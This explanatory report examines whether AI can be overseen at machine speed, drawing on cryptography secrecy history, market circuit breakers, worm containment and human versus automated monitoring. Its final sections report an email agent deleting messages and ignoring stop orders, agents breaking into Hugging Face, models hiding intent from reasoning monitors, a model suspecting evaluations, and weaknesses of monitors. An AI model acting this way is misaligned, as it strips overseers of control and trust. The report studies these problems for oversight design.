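In 1977, an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that speakers at its conferences might break arms export law by discussing cryptography. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key encryption, presented his students' papers himself because the university's lawyers thought the students would be harder to defend. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, was trying to patent. It lifted the order within months, after protests.

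The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a panel of academics and officials recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. Some researchers took part, but the arrangement worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper agreed to wait before releasing it. In 1989, the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and Xerox decided not to publish it. One of the outside reviewers gave the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

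On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly gone to the US government themselves and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

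On 2 December, the NSA had already urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to those standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two most widely used kinds of public-key encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's advice. But the government also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was.

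The companies publish some of these discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-discovered attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the successor to DES. In November, the company published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum schemes that would need an impossibly large quantum computer. None of these attacks threatened a system in use, but the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. Attackers would learn a published method long before most organisations could replace that cryptography.

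VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the government asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal the results, and that officials have rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and steps to keep ordinary customers from using AI to find weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the agency could get a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their work. These plans may change, since they come from a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed people, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) notes.

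This would go well beyond the voluntary review of 1981, and it might also be easier to enforce. In 1981 the NSA had to persuade professors at many universities, who wanted to publish and needed little more than pencil and paper for their research. The strongest AI models belong to a few companies that can restrict who sees the results. The government's aim has also partly reversed, from holding back strong encryption abroad in the 1990s to pressing everyone to adopt stronger encryption quickly now.

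Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, supports this policy's careful disclosure of flaws in systems that people use, but opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers.

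Some secret discoveries in cryptography have stayed out of public knowledge much longer than others. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the encryption method now called RSA, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977. While developing the encryption standard DES, IBM's designers discovered a powerful method of attack. They strengthened DES against it in 1974 and kept the attack secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders published the attack about 16 years later.

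A secret of the second kind is useful because defenders can prepare while attackers don't know about it. I doubt the new one will last 16 years, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and other labs will soon have models as strong as theirs.

### Did the controls fail, or did they buy time?

In *H200*, which argues against today's controls on AI chips, the technology policy analyst James Lewis counts both the computer and encryption limits as failures. He argues that buyers evaded the MTOPS limits by combining slower chips, that officials had to keep raising the limits to match foreign supply, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. American software companies had an early lead in encryption but were losing customers to foreign rivals until the restrictions ended.

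The evidence on encryption mostly supports him. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. Anyone determined to hide from the NSA could have used one of these products. The limits mainly affected people who never thought about encryption and used whatever came with their browser. The limits may still have been valuable to the NSA, which could read more foreign messages for most of a decade, but the agency has never published an account of what it learned.

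Lewis's case against the computer limits is less complete. China might have built a chip industry even without the limits, and it bought only about 3% of American computer exports in 2004, so the licences cannot have cost the whole industry much. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the woeful state of Soviet-bloc technology, which became clear after the Cold War, as a sign that CoCom had worked. But central planning probably caused much of that weakness, and its effects are hard to separate from CoCom's.

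In the 1990s, the limits on computer speed probably delayed a weapons designer who needed one very fast machine by roughly two years, but hardly delayed a codebreaker, whose work could run on a cluster. American and Japanese companies were already competing to sell machines of about 20,000 MTOPS in 1998, but a civilian buyer in China needed a licence to get one until the rules changed in February 2000.

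Much AI misuse resembles codebreaking in this respect. A fraudster who wants to send a million messages can divide them among a thousand slow copies of a model working independently. A limit on each machine's speed would do little to stop this, though a limit on the total number of machines might.

A delay also has to be long enough for someone to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to post-quantum encryption to the first half of 2027, so for their systems the secret needs to be kept for about seven months. Earlier US government plans gave federal agencies until 2035 to switch. Even a quick switch will come too late for some messages because, the NSA warns, adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later.

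## What have markets and networks learned from machines that outrun people?

Secrecy can give defenders months to prepare, but a stock exchange may have only seconds to stop a faulty trading program. For decades, exchanges have dealt with software that acts faster than people, and they now rely on automatic controls that reject orders or halt trading. Engineers have also calculated how quickly automatic blocking would have to act against a computer worm. Most of the market incidents below were accidents, but they are relevant to misuse because a rule that halts trading after a sharp fall applies whether fraud or a typing error caused the fall.

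### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The share regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took almost five months to reconstruct the events. Their joint report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins with one large sale.

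At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which the company made with a mixture of manual orders and more cautious programs, had taken more than five hours.

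Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They soon held about 3,300 contracts and started selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. A contract traded ten times counted as ten contracts of volume, even though none of the buyers wanted to keep it. This trading therefore raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

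| New York time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The large sale begins. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7%. Standing orders to buy drop below 1% of their morning level. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilises and soon starts to recover. |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares keep falling, a few of them to one cent. |
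| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

The five-second pause was too short for a person to find out what was going on, but long enough for selling pressure to ease and new buy orders to arrive. One crash is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing fits, and the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 as prices rose.

No shared rule paused trading in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. The remaining quotes included placeholder prices as low as a cent and as high as $100,000, which firms had posted only because they had to quote some price at all times. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes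 earlier. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed, but let trades with smaller price differences stand, including sales at a 50% loss.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. The futures exchange objected that the fund company's orders made up less than 9% of trading while its program ran. The program had also sold only about 35,000 of its contracts by 2:45, so it sold more than half of them during the recovery. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied the exchange's records, found in 2017 that high-frequency traders did not change their usual trading pattern as prices fell. If so, ordinary programs reacting to one another when buyers were scarce could have caused the crash without any malfunction.

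American prosecutors also blamed a person, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015, they charged him with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders that one plans to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, on the day of the crash he placed about $200 million of orders betting on a fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to two counts in 2016. But he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest fall, and in 2017 the researchers Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

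The five-second pause worked without anyone knowing who was responsible, while prosecutors needed almost five years to charge Sarao. Investigations took so long partly because regulators had no single record of orders across all exchanges. The SEC ordered the industry to build one in 2012, and firms began reporting to it in 2020.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a server that a technician had missed during an update.

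Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. New software for these servers reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, it had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing the function again. The setting now started the new software on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

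That morning, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $170,000 per second.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

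The engineers guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market, and the system kept trading while the engineers looked for the problem.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders in about a second. The company had recently missed a chance to discover this weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could fail in similar ways.

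### Checking orders before they reach the exchange

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. The market access rule, adopted in November 2010, makes every broker with direct access to an exchange check orders automatically before sending them. The broker's software must reject any order that would push the customer's total exposure, or the broker's own, over a preset limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply.

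Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its systems and concluded that they met the rule. The review listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The case shows what can happen when a check is missing, but provides little evidence of how well checks work at firms that have them.

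In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up showed hundreds of warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading them all, and it stopped none of the order. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

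### Halting a share or a whole market

A broker's checks cannot stop a crash that builds up from many acceptable orders, so exchanges also watch prices. The SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares in June 2010, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading that share for five minutes. Trades at absurd prices could still happen just before the pause began.

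Price bands, which replaced this rule from 2013, prevent those trades. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, exchanges may not carry out a trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share stops trading everywhere in the United States for five minutes. A share can still lose half its value on real news, but it must fall in stages.

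The bands have worked less well when many shares move at once. On 24 August 2015, they triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but should be worth as much as the investments they hold. Traders could not easily value a fund when some of its holdings had stopped trading, so some funds fell much further than their holdings. Exchanges later changed the rules for the start of the trading day. In June 2024, a fault in the software that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway shares, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at about $185. The exchange cancelled those trades.

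Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares. The United States introduced them after the crash of October 1987. The flash crash of 2010 did not trigger them because they then required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index. Regulators later tightened the thresholds. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

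In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the index reached the 7% threshold on four days and never reached 13%. On three of those days it closed below where trading had stopped. The halts are meant to give people time to think, not to dictate their conclusions, and the bad news was real, so the lower closes don't mean the halts failed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, although the exchanges were assessing their own rules.

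China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5% fall in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. On 7 January, the market hit the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening and the second only a couple of minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

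After the first halt, Chinese investors were only two percentage points from being unable to sell until the next day, so they had a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect. The American thresholds are further apart, so prices can fall further after a halt before trading stops again. *Who Can Say No* uses stock exchange halts as a model for AI because people choose the threshold in advance, while they are calm. That is an advantage, but Chinese officials also set their thresholds calmly, and within four trading days they discovered that the thresholds made people panic.

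### Off-switches and deliberate delays

Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have an off-switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange. Their monitoring systems must raise an alarm within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's rate, a firm would make about 7,400 trades in those five seconds, and cancelling outstanding orders would not reverse them. An off-switch can therefore limit a loss, but firms also need pre-trade limits to contain losses in the first few seconds. Firms rarely publicise using their off-switches, so outsiders have little evidence of how well they work.

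Some exchanges slow everyone down slightly. IEX, which became an American stock exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre. Without the delay, when a share's price changed on another exchange, a very fast trader could buy from someone on IEX at the old price before IEX's computers had updated it. The delay gives slower machines time to keep up with faster ones, but it is hundreds of times shorter than a blink, so it doesn't help people react.

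Such delays need careful design. Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found signs that trading conditions improved after IEX became an exchange. The Canadian exchange Alpha let some orders skip its delay of one to three milliseconds. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that trading costs rose across the wider market, because traders who could skip the delay had time to withdraw their offers before the delayed orders arrived.

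### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

The internet has no central body that can halt everyone, as an exchange can. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading among computers that ran Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calculated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

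Slammer was fast because it was simple. Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled every 37 minutes, had to contact each machine and wait for an answer before sending its code. Slammer's entire 376-byte program fitted into a single packet, the small unit of data that computers send over the internet. Each infected machine could send copies to random addresses without waiting for replies, at an average of about 4,000 per second early in the outbreak. After three minutes, the worm was sending 55 million copies a second, and its growth slowed because it was clogging the networks it spread through.

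Slammer's traffic alone disabled cash machines, disrupted an emergency call centre and led airlines to cancel flights, although the worm contained no instructions to damage anything. Many network operators started blocking it within an hour, which was quick by human standards. That relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. Blocking was also easier because the worm used a channel that few essential services needed. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did.

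### How fast would automatic blocking have to be?

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a simulation study from the same year, calculated what it would take to contain a worm automatically. The internet then had $2^{32}$ possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. If a worm tries $r$ random addresses per second and $N$ of all addresses belong to vulnerable machines, an infected machine finds its first victim after an average of:

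$$t = \frac{2^{32}}{rN}$$

For a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten attempts per second, the formula gives a limit of about 1,190 seconds, or 20 minutes. If all networks block each infected machine within that time, each machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. The simulations gave the same limit. For Slammer, with 75,000 machines and 4,000 attempts per second, the formula gives about 14 seconds.

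Defenders have more time if they can recognise the worm's code, because identifying one copy lets them block every other copy, including those on machines they do not yet know about. In the Code Red example, this extended the time they had to react from 20 minutes to two hours. A worm making 1,000 attempts per second would still leave them only two minutes.

These limits assume that every network takes part. With more realistic coverage, reacting faster helped much less. When three quarters of customer networks blocked a worm like Code Red after two hours, it still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. When the 40 largest internet providers blocked it instead, it reached less than 5%, because most traffic passes through them. But a worm ten times as fast infected at least 18% of machines even when the 100 largest providers reacted in under a second, because it spread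 through the 0.3% of connections between networks that they didn't cover.

The study used worms that choose addresses at random and never change their code. Defenders would lose the extra time against a worm that rewrites itself for each victim, because recognising one copy would not help them recognise the next. AI could make such rewriting easier.

The formula also shows that reducing the number of vulnerable machines helps as much as slowing the worm. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before Slammer appeared. In the following years, software companies made firewalls and automatic updates standard, which protect machines without anyone having to react but have not eliminated worms. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of its spread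 within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before running, without knowing this would stop it.

### Which of the markets' advantages do AI services share?

Only registered brokers can send orders to an American stock exchange, so the SEC knows whom to hold responsible for checking those orders. Brokers also have a financial reason to check, because they may have to pay for a customer's trades, and Knight's own error cost it far more than the fine. A company that sells access to an AI model can also check requests and cap a customer's spending. But AI customers need no licence, and when one of them defrauds a stranger, the stranger usually bears the loss. People who run open-weight models privately bypass these checks.

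An exchange can also halt trading in a share it lists, and all other exchanges must then do the same. An AI company can stop its own model for every customer at once, but it can't stop a rival's. An attacker can therefore switch to a rival's model, much as the simulated worm spread through the few connections that nobody was blocking.

Exchanges can cancel trades because the shares and the money change hands later. Settlement took three business days in 2010 and has taken one since 2024. An AI company can't recall a phishing email, so any useful pause has to come from someone else, such as the victim's bank.

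In markets, price is also a good measure of trouble, because everyone can see a share fall by 10%, whatever the reason. AI services have no equivalent. The number of requests is a poor substitute, because the several requests per second in the Chinese espionage campaign could look like the work of a busy software team. The flash crash shows the danger of relying on activity alone, since the program that kept selling treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more.

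Weapons lack most of these advantages. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns of "flash wars", in which one country's AI predicts an attack and moves forces in defence, another country's AI interprets this as preparation for an attack, and each response seems to confirm the other's prediction. He recommends deliberate friction, such as human approval before escalation and limits on how quickly models can update without oversight. But no exchange can pause both armies, and nobody can undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel trades. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start working on rules for autonomous weapons. They have two years to propose them, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules could be binding or optional. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the meeting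 had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding ones (ICRC (2026)).

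## Can people or other machines oversee AI at this speed?

AI services have no warning signal as clear as a falling share price, so people or machines have to examine the decisions themselves. Suppose a company's agents make a million decisions a day, and its staff check a random 1% of them at two minutes each. The 10,000 checks take about 333 hours, which is a day's work for 42 people. Checking every decision would take about 4,200 people.

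If the company's decisions grew 3.4-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity does, checking 1% of them would take about 140 people after one year and 19,000 after five. At the 0.5 million to 20 million decisions per second in Epoch AI's estimate, checking 1% would take 1.8 million to 72 million people.

A small sample is still useful against large campaigns. If an attacker makes 1,000 of the million decisions harmful, a random 1% sample will include about ten of them, and almost certainly at least one. If only ten are harmful, the sample has about a 10% chance of including any.

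### How well do people check machines?

These figures assume that reviewers recognise a harmful decision when they see it, and experiments give several reasons to doubt that. One reason is that people tend to defer to machine advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists judged about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. Reviewers do better if they form their own opinion before seeing the machine's, but that takes longer.

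Attention also fades. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) cites more recent research to argue that tired reviewers of AI output soon approve it with little scrutiny.

Human oversight is harder when harmful decisions are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Harmful AI decisions may be far rarer than one in a hundred.

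Software companies have seen the same problem with security warnings. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study in which users of Google's Chrome browser clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections. It also cites a 2020 review which found that attention to a repeated warning starts to decline after two or three exposures. Many of the browser warnings were false alarms, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but people learned to ignore the real ones too.

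People who use AI agents behave similarly. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) cites figures Anthropic published in August 2026 about its programming agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The approval rate alone proves little, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The low catch rate for human review is much more worrying. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful decisions they checked, the 1% sample's chance of exposing the attacker with 1,000 harmful decisions would fall from near certainty to about 74%.

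*Unless* considers the figures credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to make human review of its own product look bad. But Anthropic published them when it made automatic mode the default in Claude Code, a change the figures support.

Independent evidence comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny an AI agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, but many of them also blocked safe commands. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands.

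The players knew they were being tested, and about a third of the commands they saw were threats. Threats are rare in ordinary work, so based on Wolfe's result, people would probably miss more of them there. But a professional might take more care with a real company's files than a player does in a game.

It is less clear that working with AI makes people careless. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 software developers before and after they began working with agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers on projects without agents, so something else probably caused the change. The developers with agents also tested their code slightly more.

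Even people who carefully review an AI agent's code may overlook the agent's other actions. Reading the finished code does not show them which files the agent opened or which websites it contacted. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use such agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

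### Approving, supervising and auditing

"Human oversight" can refer to quite different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, which requires people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The harms they can still prevent depend on when they intervene.

| Kind of oversight | What the overseer does | Harm the overseer can still prevent |
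|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect | Any harm the overseer recognises, including harm nobody can undo |
| Supervision | Watches the system work and can interrupt it | Harm that has not yet happened when the interruption takes effect |
| Auditing | Checks a sample of decisions afterwards | Repetition of the harm |

Requiring a person to approve each decision offers the most protection but is the slowest form of oversight. At two minutes each, one person can approve 240 decisions in an eight-hour day. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed could make about 1,500 in that time, if each takes 1,000 tokens. Waiting for approval every time would make it about seven times slower. Digital Applied therefore suggests deciding when to require approval by whether an action can be undone. A company might let an agent edit a draft freely but require a person's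 approval before it deletes a customer database.

Approving actions one at a time also misses harm that appears only when the actions are combined. OpenAI points out that its long-running models may work for hours, days or weeks, so a check on each action no longer shows what the whole series is for. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, each task the attackers gave Claude likewise looked legitimate.

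Supervision scales better because one person can watch many agents, but it depends on a working off switch. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, let an agent called OpenClaw look through her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how she told it to suggest deletions but make none without her approval. The agent had followed this rule for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction while condensing the contents to fit its working memory. It began deleting messages and kept going when she ordered it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

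The deletions were an accident rather than misuse, but they illustrate what supervisors need. Gaube and colleagues say that overseers must understand when to act and have enough control to do so, which is close to Wiener's advice of 1960. Yue understood the problem at once but had no immediate way to stop the deletions. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without such power creates only an illusion of human control. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* argues that its provisions suit agents poorly because agents are built to work largely without human involvement.

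Auditing comes too late to change the decisions in the sample. It can still show that a customer is running a fraud, so the company can close the account, or that a filter has stopped working, so engineers can repair it. It is most useful against campaigns that last longer than the audit takes.

For misuse, it also matters who the overseer is. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) discusses a 2025 hacking operation much like the one Anthropic reported, and concludes that the people directing it had less control than they believed. But those people were the attackers, and more control would have made them more dangerous, so useful oversight had to come from the company that provided the AI or from the organisations under attack.

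### Why use machines to check machines?

*Delegation Without Living Governance* argues that rules written in advance and investigations held afterwards both fail when AI makes thousands of decisions in quick succession, so oversight must operate while the system runs. It relies partly on a law from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, which it reads as requiring a regulator to match the complexity and speed of whatever it regulates. Ashby's law is about variety, though, and requires a regulator to have enough different responses for the different disturbances it may face. The paper's conclusion about timing still follows from Wiener's point that feedback is useless if it comes too late.

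An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that checks an AI system's requests or actions. Its main advantage is that it runs on the same kinds of chip as the systems it checks. If a company installs 3.4 times as many chips and reserves the same share for monitoring, it can check 3.4 times as many decisions without hiring and training 3.4 times as many reviewers. Faster chips also let each monitor respond sooner.

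Checking a decision can take less computation than making it, because a monitor mostly reads text rather than writing it. Reading 1,000 tokens takes about a quarter as much arithmetic as writing them, by Epoch AI's figures. Using a smaller model or a simple filter as the monitor takes even less.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that work in stages. Simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are more capable but use more computation. The investigators check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of harm such as data theft. OpenAI built this system in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and uses it while training and testing its strongest models. The company estimates that monitoring takes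 about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, although this varies a lot between tasks.

At that rate, machine monitoring is much cheaper than human review. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, checking 1% of a million decisions costs about $10,000 a day. Producing the million decisions costs between $4,000 and $25,000 at the prices given earlier for Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, so monitoring all of them for another 20% would cost between $800 and $5,000.

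### Rare harms and false alarms

A monitor that is right nearly every time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that ten of the company's million daily decisions are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9.5 harmful decisions on an average day and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about 105 for each true one. The chance that a given alarm is true is:

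$$\frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9\%$$

The ratio of false to true alarms depends on how common harmful decisions are. If 1,000 of the million decisions were harmful, the same monitor would raise 950 true alarms and 999 false ones. A monitor that performs well in a test full of attacks may therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

Even at 105 to one, the monitor saves people a lot of work, because they read only what it flags. A second monitor can reduce the number of alarms further. The table assumes that it keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones.

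| What people read | Decisions per day | Harmful decisions among them | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 42 |
| Alarms from one monitor | about 1,010 | 9.5 | about 4 |
| Alarms that pass a second monitor | about 19 | about 9 | fewer than 1 |

Four people reading alarms would see 95 times as many harmful decisions as 42 people reading a random sample. They would still have to recognise them, and a reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms is likely to expect another. If they missed a third, like the players in the browser game, they would stop about six of the ten. If they caught 13.6%, like the reviewers in Anthropic's figures, they would stop one or two.

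The company could instead let the monitor act alone. If the monitor blocked every decision it flagged, it would block about 1,000 harmless ones a day, or one in a thousand. Customers might accept this if they could rephrase the request or appeal. If the company closed an account after every alarm, it would punish far more honest customers than criminals. A mistaken refusal can also harm defenders, as when commercial AI services refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems.

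### What can go wrong with automated monitors?

The cost of monitoring is a bigger obstacle than it seems when compared with human wages. If a company has a fixed number of chips and monitoring adds 20% to the computing its ordinary work needs, it has to give up about a sixth of that work. A competitor that does not monitor can use those chips to serve more customers. OpenAI accepted the expense for its own research after a serious incident, but not every company will necessarily accept it for every customer.

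Monitors may also share weaknesses. Two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful decisions would together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were unrelated. If both came from the same model, they might miss the same decisions, and the combined rate would still be 5%. The second monitor in the table may be less accurate than assumed, because the only harmless decisions it reviews are those the first one flagged.

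Many monitors rely on the reasoning that an AI model writes before it acts, but that reasoning may not reflect what the model is doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's research in 2025 found that such monitoring does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. Developers can reduce the risk that a model hides its intent by not penalising it in training for what it writes in its reasoning.

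On 2 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models before release, reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). In one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be undergoing an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, researchers cannot easily use tests to find out what a monitor would miss in real use.

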